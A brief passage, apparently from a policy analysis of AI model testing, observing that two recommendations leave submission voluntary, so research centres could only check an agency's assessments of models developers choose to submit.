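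Neither recommendation would require a developer to submit a model. The research centres could correct the NSA if it misjudged a model it had tested, but they would have nothing to assess if the developer decided its model wasn't worth submitting.
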